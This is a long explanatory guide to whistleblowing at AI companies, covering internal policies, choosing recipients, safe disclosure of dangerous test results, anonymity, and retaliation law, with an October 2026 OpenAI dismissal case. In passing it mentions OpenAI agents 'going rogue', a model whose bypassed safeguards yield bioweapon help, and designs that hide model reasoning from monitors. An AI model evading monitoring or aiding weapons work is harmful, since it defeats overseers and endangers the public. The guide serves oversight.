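According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, the last three companies have disclosed that they have whistleblowing policies but have not published the full documents, so an applicant cannot check whether the policies are good. Any of these companies that is a large frontier developer must offer an anonymous channel, whether or not it publishes the details.

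Contractors and former staff have particular reason to be careful. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), one company acknowledged that it gave both groups fewer reporting channels and less protection from retaliation. OpenAI asks contractors to go to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI employees.

### Anthropic's process for breaches of its own policy

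Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary safety framework, Anthropic lets staff report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive who runs the policy) and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and document its findings.

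The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. If the company confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, and it may also tell the public.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions to develop and release models, so a tester who thinks a release broke the policy may be complaining about the person who approved it. When a report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Under the earlier process, which AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) described, such reports went to Anthropic's president. The current rule is an improvement, but the board member does not have to be independent of management.

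Violating Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy may not be illegal, because the company uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team who relies on California's general whistleblower law should check whether the company also violated that framework. If it violated only the voluntary policy, the engineer's only protection may be Anthropic's promise not to retaliate.

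Anthropic also has an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions. It had not published its policies on other kinds of misconduct when AIWI wrote its review.

### Outside reviews and staff surveys

AIWI has published the most detailed work on these policies. It assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy against the EU directive and Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems. It also compared the company's claims with data from the Future of Life Institute. The outside reviewers included a professor of business ethics, a San Francisco employment lawyer and a former Apple employee who had faced retaliation.

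AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) then compared the new policy with that assessment. OpenAI had at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received the feedback, so AIWI cannot take credit for all the changes.

The new policy had no clear route of appeal and no promise to measure how well the system worked. It also did not mention the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. AIWI reviewed only the document, so OpenAI may provide these in practice. The policy appears to go further than the law by opening the anonymous channel to all staff, not just those who manage safety risks.

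The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) relies on what companies report about themselves. Four companies said their policies protected people who reported in good faith, or with reasonable cause, even if they weren't certain that anyone had broken a rule. Outsiders cannot check such statements if the policy is unpublished.

There is much less evidence from staff. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies, and reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's system. It also quotes an anonymous survey in which one person expected subtle consequences for using an official channel, and another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. But AIWI does not give a sample size for the interviews or the survey, or explain how it found participants. People who agree to speak to a whistleblower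 charity may distrust their employers more than their colleagues do. These accounts show that some insiders lack confidence in the channels, but not how common the problem is.

Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many reports they receive, what happened to those reports and how many of the people who made them later left. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. None of the main AI laboratories does so regularly, though Anthropic has shared some information on the use of its channel in a review with METR. The Information reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign for laboratories to publish their policies.

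### How internal systems fail

A reporting channel cannot help people who have never heard of it or are afraid to ask how it works. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. An employee at such a company might avoid the training for fear of being marked as a potential whistleblower, a problem the company could solve by training everyone.

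Reports can also reach the wrong person. A compliance team may ask a research director for technical help without realising that he made the reported decision. If the company's lawyers handle the case, they may later try to keep the investigation's records confidential as legal advice.

Anonymity is hard to preserve in small teams. OpenAI promises that it cannot use data from its hotline to identify a caller, but the content of a report can still reveal who made it. If eight people saw a failed test and only two of them argued against the release, their manager will probably suspect those two. Leaving out details would make the caller harder to identify, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a vague report. The caller could instead wait until more people have seen the result, which delays the report, or refer only to documents that many colleagues can open.

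Owning shares in the company can discourage employees from reporting a concern. A report that delays a major model could reduce the value of the whole team's equity, and colleagues may resent the person who made it. An investigator who owns shares also has a reason to prefer a reassuring answer. Companies could reduce the problem by paying the people who handle reports in cash and having directors who own no shares make the final decision.

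An internal reporting system can also fail when everyone follows the procedure. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives about security before the company's agents went rogue. The executives had the power to act but chose to keep to the schedule, so a better hotline would have made little difference.

### Whether to report internally first

Reporting internally is often the fastest way to fix an honest mistake. Colleagues already understand the test and may be able to stop a release the same day. The tester may also discover that she was wrong before accusing anyone in public. New York and British law tend to favour reporting internally first.

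Internal reports may also benefit companies. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented fines or lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

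Most people seem to report concerns inside their company first, whatever they are advised to do. According to AIWI, about three quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had done so. *Call on AI companies*, a forum post for AIWI's campaign, predicts that staff will also raise most AI risks internally first, and argues that internal channels therefore have to work.

The argument against reporting internally first is that it exposes the employee to retaliation. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's legal department.

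The 95% figure does not show how risky an internal report is, because the risk also depends on what share of all whistleblowers reported internally first. If that share were 75%, internal reporters would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as people who went straight to an outside authority. If it were 95%, the two groups would have faced the same risk. Nobody knows the true share, because the SEC's figure of three quarters covers only people who won awards. Internal reporting still likely carries some extra risk, since an employer cannot easily punish someone for a confidential outside report it doesn't know about.

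An internal report takes time and can alert a dishonest manager, who may then destroy evidence. It may also provide less legal protection than a report to a regulator, as it does under the Dodd-Frank Act.

For an ordinary error or a disagreement about a test, the tester should normally start with her team or an internal channel. She should consider going straight to an authority if senior managers already know about the danger and have decided to accept it, if the report would reach the person she accuses, or if the company is about to release the model. Requiring everyone to report internally first would be a mistake, because it would give the company advance notice in these cases.

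She can also report both inside the company and to outside authorities. SB 53 protects covered employees for either kind of report, and OpenAI's policy allows staff to contact outside authorities without telling the company. Whichever order she chooses, she should first speak to her own lawyer and decide how long she will wait for an answer. If the release is two weeks away, 30 days is too long to wait for an update.

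## Taking a concern outside without exposing sensitive information

An employee who reports a concern outside the company must give the recipient enough information to act on without exposing secrets that could be sold or used in an attack. This is usually possible because an investigator with legal powers can demand the evidence from the company once they know what to ask for.

### The procedure in order

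1. Talk to a lawyer before copying or sending anything. A report can be lawful even though the employee broke the law to collect her evidence, and courts have only sometimes excused people who copied documents to prove a case.
2. State the concern in the fewest facts that support it. The recipient needs to know what happened, when, why it is dangerous or unlawful, and where to find the proof.
3. Sort the material by the harm it could do in the wrong hands, and remove whatever the recipient does not need.
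4. Choose a recipient who is legally entitled to receive what remains.
5. Keep a dated record of whom she told and how they replied. She should leave confidential details out of her own notes.
6. Plan for the company to identify her. She needs savings and a lawyer who can act quickly. If her visa depends on her job, she also needs immigration advice, since people on the common H-1B work visa generally have at most 60 days to find a new sponsor or make other arrangements.

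AIWI believes most insiders seek help far too late. For those worried about cost, one fund AIWI lists offers free legal advice before a disclosure and can also pay for living expenses, security and mental health care.

### Sorting the material

| Class | Example | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business information | The date of a release meeting | Include it only if the concern depends on it |
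| Trade secrets | Source code, training methods | Describe them instead of copying them, and only in confidence to an official or a lawyer |
| Security weaknesses | A way round the controls on model weights | Report that the weakness exists, and give the steps only to someone who can fix it |
| Weapons-relevant findings | Prompts and answers that help someone make a pathogen | Leave them out and say where a qualified reviewer can inspect them |
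| Export-controlled material | Technical data covered by US export rules | Ask a lawyer before showing it to anyone abroad or to a foreign national in the United States |
| Classified material | Work for a defence or intelligence agency | Use only the government's authorised channels |

A single test log can belong to several of these classes, and the strictest rule then applies to the whole document. Trade secret immunity does not override the rules on classified or export-controlled material. An employee who emails controlled data to a journalist in London or an official in Brussels could therefore commit an export offence, even if the danger they are reporting is real.

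Lawyers without the right clearance cannot lawfully receive classified documents, and neither can most support organisations. An employee on a classified project can get general advice from a specialist before taking the concern to the agency's inspector general. One such specialist is WHISPeR, which AIWI lists as giving free legal help to national security whistleblowers in the United States.

Weapons-relevant findings need special care even when no secrecy law covers them. LawAI warns that protecting public disclosure of a model's dangerous abilities could help criminals or foreign powers reproduce them. A tester who posted her full results to warn people might therefore increase the danger.

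### Comparing recipients

| Recipient | Legal protection for the employee | Technical competence | Confidentiality | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Good for safety staff in California; other employees need to suspect a breach of law | Not publicly known | Officials protect the caller's identity during their first review | Can sue under SB 53 |
| New York Attorney General | Good for New York workers, who must normally tell their employer first | New AI unit | Accepts anonymous reports | Can sue under several laws |
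| Congress | Patchy; clearest for fraud at a listed company | Varies by office | Depends on the office | Committees can demand documents and hold hearings |
| SEC | Good for reports of securities violations | Strong on finance | Accepts anonymous reports | Can penalise companies that mislead investors |
| The federal AI testing centre | SB 53 probably covers reports from safety staff in California | Tests frontier models | Depends on its procedures | Can examine models but is not a regulator |
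| Legal support organisation | No general protection from dismissal, though the law protects confidential legal advice | Often little on AI | Strong if a lawyer handles the case | Can approach authorities for her |
| Journalist | Usually none for staff at private US companies | Varies | Relies on a promise, which many states' laws support | Publicity |

The California Attorney General is probably the safest choice for a San Francisco tester worried about a dangerous but lawful release. An engineer who thinks his publicly traded employer has lied to investors is better protected if he reports to the SEC, though he may have to explain the technology to its staff. Congress can draw attention to a problem that no regulator covers. But a member's office may want to use the information in public, so an employee should agree with the office on how it will handle her report before she shares details.

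She can also approach several bodies. AIWI describes how Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, worked with the legal group Whistleblower Aid to send disclosures to the SEC, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and congressional committees. Contacting more than one body makes it more likely that someone will act, but more people could reveal her identity, and she needs to check her legal protection for each recipient.

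Journalists are most useful when the public can safely know the whole story. Press coverage of OpenAI's exit agreements led the company to change its policy within a week, and the contracts contained nothing that could help a terrorist. A bioweapon test is a much worse subject for a leak. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* mentions SecureDrop, a system that lets sources contact journalists anonymously and can make them harder to trace. Using it does not make a disclosure lawful.

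### New York's whistleblower portal

In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked workers with inside knowledge of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to contact her office through its online portal. They can file anonymously, and her alert did not identify a company or investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

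The portal is much older than a legal commentary on Mondaq suggests in describing it as opened for this purpose. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2019) announced its launch in October 2019. At that time, users had to install Tor, software that hides their location by sending internet traffic through several computers. The firm explains that each user received a code for exchanging further messages with officials without giving a name. Follow-up matters because an investigator can rarely settle a technical question from one short message.

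New York Attorney General James can already pursue companies for weak data security under the state's SHIELD Act, and for hacking under federal law. From January 2027 she can also enforce the RAISE Act. In November 2026 she created an AI unit to lead that work and lend technical expertise to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit is too new to have a record, but it should help her office understand a failed safety test.

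New York Attorney General James's invitation to report to her could mislead staff in other states. SB 53 does not list her as a recipient for reports of a danger that breaks no law, so a California tester who accepted the invitation in good faith could lose protection.

### Third Opinion and Psst

Some employees do not yet know whether they have anything worth reporting. AIWI's *Third Opinion* lets them ask outside experts a question without revealing confidential facts or naming their employer. An employee submits the question anonymously, and AIWI's staff help her refine it. They then find independent experts and pass on their answers. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

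AIWI illustrates the service with Tom, an invented employee whose laboratory does not publish its model tests. Tom first asks whether his laboratory should publish them. After talking to AIWI, he asks what should determine whether any laboratory publishes such tests, and what leading companies have done before. The new questions reveal less about his employer, and they are more useful because he can apply the answers to facts the experts never see.

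The experts can be wrong, however, and they cannot notice a problem in facts that an employee withholds. Their answers can also take several weeks, which is too long for someone trying to stop a release that is days away. If an employee needs to discuss confidential facts, AIWI refers her to lawyers. Most whistleblower organisations lack AI specialists, so AIWI also offers to supply that expertise.

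Psst, a nonprofit founded to support technology workers, tries to help people who are afraid to be the first to speak. Its digital safe holds an employee's information until colleagues report something similar. According to the Applied Social Media Lab, which worked on the design, the system checks that each person is a real insider, encrypts their report, and unlocks reports only when enough of them match on company and subject.

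In Psst's first year, about 100 people asked for support and 55 employees used a test version of the safe, according to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists. One was Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, who later sued Meta, alleging that it ignored serious security flaws.

Users still have to trust Psst's lawyers. Psst asks users some questions so that its legal team can decide whether to decrypt their information and contact them. Time reports that a lawyer has access to the decryption key and that an opponent could sue to obtain it. Legal privilege should help Psst resist such a lawsuit, but it offers little protection against a hostile government or a thief.

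Matching works best for a problem that many people notice over several months, such as a habit of skipping safety tests. It may fail when only one person knows about a danger, because no second report will arrive. In an urgent case, the employee should ask Psst for legal advice instead of waiting for a match.

### Why removing a name may not hide the source

The facts in a report can identify the person who made it. Suppose 300 employees can open a test result, 40 of them have opened it, and 12 attended the meeting where managers discussed it. Only four of those 12 also saw an early draft that managers later changed. A newspaper story that quotes the draft and describes the meeting would narrow the suspects to those four people, even if it named no one.

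Computer records can narrow the search further by showing who opened a file shortly before a reporter called, and a document may carry hidden details about who downloaded it. A company can also give each employee a slightly different version of a memo and see which wording appears in the press. Retyping the memo would remove the hidden details but not the distinctive wording.

AIWI suggests imagining that a knowledgeable colleague reads the question. If the colleague could work out who asked it, the question needs fewer details. AIWI also advises people to use a trusted private device and, if possible, a public network they don't normally use. They can disguise their writing style with an AI model that runs on their own computer. AIWI acknowledges that none of this guarantees anonymity.

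Staff at AI companies face an unusual risk because their employer may run the chatbot they use at home. An employee who asks it about whistleblower law, or pastes in a draft report, could leave a record on the company's systems. She should keep such questions and drafts out of her employer's products, including any AI assistant at work.

An official still needs some details, such as a date or the name of a model. The employee may therefore have to accept a higher chance that the company will identify her, so she should plan before she reports.

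### The recording device at OpenAI

Companies have good reasons to watch for insiders who steal information. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Los Angeles Times article *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that the room hosted leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, and that OpenAI said it had used AI to identify the person responsible.

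Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept oral communications, which carries a sentence of up to five years, but not with espionage. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* describes their evidence, including his alleged searches for executives' meeting rooms and questions about building a recorder, allegedly sent from a chatbot account linked to his spouse. OpenAI said at the time that it had no sign he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

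The government first presented the case as a threat to national security. Prosecutors cited the one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia held by the engineer's family and his contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him. Metz and Mekelburg also report the defence's account in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. The engineer's lawyers said his wife had to leave because of immigration rules, and that electronic devices found at his home monitored things such as water use and the cat's litter box.

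By late November, prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The judge said there was no "spy story" at that point and ordered his release on a $1 million bond, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and found trade secret material on his computer. An engineer may have such material for work, so its presence alone does not prove theft. He has pleaded not guilty, and the court has set his trial for 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

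The conviction of a former Google engineer is firmer evidence that insiders can be a threat. ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology* describes the 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, who allegedly uploaded hundreds of confidential files to a personal cloud account while secretly working with two Chinese companies. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information, NDTV reports.

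If a laboratory lets all its staff read everything, an outsider could also take a great deal through one stolen account. The size and complexity of OpenAI's main code repository may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. In October 2026, the security company Cathedral Systems said it had entered Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models.

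### Controls that stop theft but not reports

The controls that best protect a laboratory's most valuable secrets need not hinder whistleblowers. Nobody needs model weights to report a danger, so a company can limit access to them to a few people and require two of those people to approve any transfer. It can also block large uploads to personal accounts, since an honest report does not require hundreds of files. None of these controls would have found a recorder behind a television, so a company also has to search its meeting rooms regularly to find such devices.

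If only five loyal managers can see a failed test result, it is harder to steal, but the public is also less likely to hear about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers whistleblower programmes as one way to check whether countries follow rules on AI. It favours narrow, non-public reports and warns that such programmes depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A laboratory could let all its safety staff read release decisions and test results on screen but block downloads.

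Access logs are a harder problem because security staff need them to catch thieves, but a manager could use them to find out who contacted the Attorney General. The company could require approval from an independent director before anyone searches the logs for the source of a report. It could also let staff ask an independent custodian to preserve a record, so that they would not have to take a copy home to prevent its deletion.

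These controls also need clear written rules, because staff who cannot tell what counts as mishandling information may avoid making lawful reports. OpenAI cited information handling when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The rules should state that employees may make a confidential report to an authority, and give examples of material they should describe without copying.

Wide access to test results exposes some secrets, so the most dangerous prompts and answers should stay with the few people who need them. Other safety staff can still learn that a model failed a bioweapon test without seeing how to make the weapon.

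### Turning a dangerous test result into a safe report

Suppose the San Francisco tester finds in January 2027 that a new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon once someone has bypassed its safeguards. The company approves the release anyway and claims in a published risk assessment that the safeguards held in every test. Her 60-page log contains the prompts, the model's answers, the name of the pathogen and an expert's notes on which steps would work.

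After taking legal advice, she leaves the log where it is and sends California's Attorney General this statement:

> In January 2027, Company X tested an unreleased model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Once testers had bypassed the safeguards, the model exceeded the company's own limit for severe risk in most attempts. Managers discussed this result on 22 January and approved the release for 15 February. In its risk assessment of 28 January, the company claims that the safeguards held in every test, which appears to be materially false. The January test records and the minutes of the 22 January meeting should settle the question. This letter leaves out the method and the model's answers because they could help someone repeat the result. A biosecurity expert should inspect them at a secure site.

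The official now has a possible breach of SB 53, two sets of records to request and a deadline. He can see that the company's public statement conflicts with its test result without understanding the biology, which an expert can check later.

The letter doesn't name a pathogen or include a prompt or laboratory method that a criminal could use. A leak could still do some harm, because people would learn that this model's safeguards can fail. The tester should therefore send the letter through a confidential channel and not publish it, even with the company's name removed.

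Giving the date of the 22 January meeting could also expose her, since few people attended. She could leave it out, but the official would then find it harder to show that managers knew about the result. He can help by asking the company for every dangerous-capability test from the past three months and the minutes of all its release meetings. The company would know someone was investigating but would have less idea which test had prompted the request.

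SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek a fine for the false statement, but it gives him no specific power to block the release. A request for records before 15 February might still persuade the company to wait. If the company had described the failed test honestly, the Attorney General might have no violation to pursue. The tester would then have to replace the sentence about a false statement with her reasons for thinking the release is dangerous.

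## Proving retaliation

Few employers admit dismissing someone for reporting a danger. They usually give another reason, such as poor work or a breach of confidentiality rules, and sometimes that reason is true. A court then has to decide how much the report contributed to the dismissal.

### The four elements of a claim

Under most American whistleblower laws, an employee has to show that she made a protected disclosure, that her employer knew or suspected this, that the employer then harmed her, and that the disclosure helped to cause the harm. She has to show that each is more likely true than not.

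A whistleblower also has to link the retaliation to a protected act. Suppose a tester tells her manager about a dangerous result and criticises the company's strategy in a post on X. The law may protect the report but not the post, so she needs evidence that the company retaliated because of the report.

Anonymity makes the employer's knowledge harder to prove. If a whistleblower used a hotline without giving her name, the company can say it didn't know who called. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code helps because it also covers people who the employer merely believes have reported something or are about to. A company may be liable even if the executive who signed the dismissal didn't know about the report, as long as a manager who did know steered the decision.

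Dismissal and demotion clearly count as harm, but unfriendliness from colleagues usually doesn't. Cases between these extremes are less clear. A researcher whose manager takes away her computing budget or moves her off safety work would have to show that the change seriously affected her job or her prospects.

### The contributing-factor test

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 1102.5 and SB 53, the employee must show that her report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision, even if it wasn't the main reason. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that an employee suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't have to prove that her employer intended to retaliate.

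If she succeeds, the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons even if she had not made the report. California courts explain that this standard means "highly probable", so a company with a merely plausible reason should lose. Some California courts used to make employees prove that the company's stated reason was a pretext, until the state's Supreme Court rejected that approach for section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022).

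Suppose a tester reports a failed safety test on 1 March, and on 20 March the company dismisses her for copying a confidential file to her own laptop. She admits copying it. Her lawyer finds an email in which her manager calls her "a problem since that report", which is good evidence that the report contributed to her dismissal. The company must now show that it would have dismissed her over the file alone. If ten other employees copied similar files in the past two years and the company dismissed nine of them, it has a strong defence. If it dismissed one and warned the other nine, it will probably lose, even though she broke the rule.

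The test is less favourable for an employee who has to rely on California's judge-made rule against dismissals that violate public policy. She must show that her protected conduct was a substantial reason for the dismissal.

### Evidence that counts

Timing is often the first evidence an employee has. Section 98.6 of California's Labor Code creates a presumption of retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts, including reports under section 1102.5. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason. Timing is weaker evidence if the employer had begun to discipline the employee before the report.

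Comparison with colleagues is often more persuasive, as the example of the copied file shows, but it has to be fair. A company may have good reason to treat someone who sent source code to a competitor more harshly than someone who emailed a meeting agenda to her spouse.

Courts also look for changes in the employer's explanation. If a manager cites restructuring in March, poor performance in April and a security breach in court, a judge may doubt all three. A company that stays vague avoids contradicting itself, but it will eventually have to give specific reasons to meet its burden of proof.

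The company usually has the best documents: messages between the people who made the decision, drafts of the dismissal letter and records of earlier cases. Her lawyer can demand these in a lawsuit, so she has little reason to copy them herself and give the company a genuine ground for dismissing her. She can lawfully keep her own dated notes and request a copy of her personnel file, which a California employer must normally provide within 30 days. She can also ask for written reasons for her dismissal, though California doesn't generally require private employers to provide them.

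### Remedies and deadlines

| Law | Time limit | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 180 days to complain to the US Labor Department | Reinstatement, lost pay with interest, legal costs |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Usually six years to sue | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs |
| Section 1102.5 | Generally three years to sue | Reinstatement, damages, legal costs, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
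| SB 53 | Probably three years to sue | Court orders, including temporary ones, and legal costs |
| British whistleblowing law | Seven days to ask a tribunal for interim relief; longer for the main claim | Compensation without an upper limit, possible reinstatement |

The shortest deadlines are easy to miss. A dismissed employee in London who spends two weeks looking for a lawyer can no longer ask the tribunal to keep her contract running until the hearing.

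Reinstatement may not be a complete remedy for a safety researcher, because she depends on access and on colleagues who will speak to her. A company that must take her back may still keep her away from sensitive work, and she would then have to prove that this was further retaliation. Many people settle instead and get paid sooner, but the public may then never find out whether the company broke the law.

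### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. Balesni and Korbak were safety researchers who had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang was a programme manager on its safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had allowed to examine the attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

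The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It begins with a dispute about chain-of-thought, the written reasoning a model produces before answering. Researchers can read it to see whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. In summer 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking AI companies not to adopt these designs.

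Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August he and others had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

In a related disagreement over METR, Korbak says he warned colleagues that it would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack properly. OpenAI says its vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

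On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks. Its security staff called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

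In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three dismissed safety researchers of mishandling sensitive information “outside established company procedures”. *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company also told CBS News it had found a pattern of misconduct. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that some of the information concerned how OpenAI's systems are built, according to *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was.

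The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter and posts on X. They deny leaking to The Information or sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt also denies being the source of the leak. In the letter, the three say they contacted outside groups “in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite”, as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

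| Person | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets and had permission to speak to Greenblatt | It had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
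| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

### Applying the test

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, so harm is established. The company clearly knew about some of their concerns, because Balesni had raised his with senior colleagues. OpenAI has not named the people who decided on the dismissals, so it is less clear whether they knew about every concern. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

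The three would probably have more trouble identifying a protected disclosure. They say OpenAI objected to their contact with outside safety groups, but neither METR nor Greenblatt is among the recipients that SB 53 lists. Their internal warnings are a better basis for a claim. If they worked in California and were responsible for managing catastrophic risks, SB 53 would protect a report to a manager about a specific and substantial danger. Korbak says he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and he believes it dismissed him for those warnings.

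OpenAI could reply that these were arguments about research policy. A proposal that the whole industry should avoid certain designs doesn't necessarily identify a specific danger from one company's activities. Under section 1102.5, the three would instead need reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken a law, for instance by ignoring its own safety framework. The letter and the posts don't show whether any of the three made such a report.

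Wang had signed the open letter on pacing AI development, which asked the US government to act. California also bars employers from controlling their staff's political activity, and that might cover her signature. But more than a thousand people signed the letter, so she would have to explain why OpenAI punished her and not other employees who signed.

The timing helps the three. Balesni circulated his proposal in August, so if it counts as a report under section 1102.5, the dismissal falls within California's 90-day presumption. But the leak investigation came between the proposal and the dismissal, which gives OpenAI another explanation for the timing.

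OpenAI's public statements seem inconsistent with what the three say it told them in private. Korbak says the company cited METR as the only reason for his dismissal, yet Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to its communication with METR. Wang says the company cited her access to the emails, but a spokeswoman later said that was not the problem. A court might treat these as shifting reasons. However, the three say OpenAI put nothing in writing, so their memories are the only evidence of the private explanations. OpenAI has also kept to the same general charge in public.

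The three had also openly criticised the company before, apparently without punishment. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had written that he put the risk of AI killing all humans above 10%. OpenAI could use these posts to argue that it tolerated dissent and acted only when it found a breach, but the three could argue that its tolerance ended once their objections threatened a commercially important design.

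If they showed that a protected report had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Proof that they had given an outsider details of a secret model design would probably be enough. Anthropic recently gave METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, but even then it told employees not to share model architectures with them. Proof that they had used Signal, an unapproved app, would be much weaker, particularly if other staff used it too. OpenAI questioned other people in the same investigation. If some of them had also used Signal for work and kept their jobs, the difference in treatment could decide the case.

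Because the messages were set to disappear, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to prove whether they contained secrets. Korbak describes the setting as ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. That may be true, but anyone who works with an outside evaluator would be safer using a channel that the company has approved in writing and that keeps a record.

The available evidence does not show whether the dismissals were lawful discipline or retaliation. OpenAI may be withholding details for legal or privacy reasons, and the three have not seen the case against them in writing. Koch et al. (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. That criticism is fair if the three shared what METR needed for its work, but not if they disclosed secrets that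 METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover.

### After the dismissals

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. An OpenAI research leader also told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included protecting the ability to monitor models.

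The effect on other employees may last longer. Korbak says former colleagues now fear talking to outsiders or raising safety concerns. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. Written rules would help staff avoid breaches and make it easier for OpenAI to prove them.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom and why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also asked for a promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. The letter set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI could lawfully decline to answer, but a committee could subpoena the same records. Neither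 Constantin nor the Wall Street Journal reports a lawsuit by the three, and an arbitration clause could keep any claim out of public view.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

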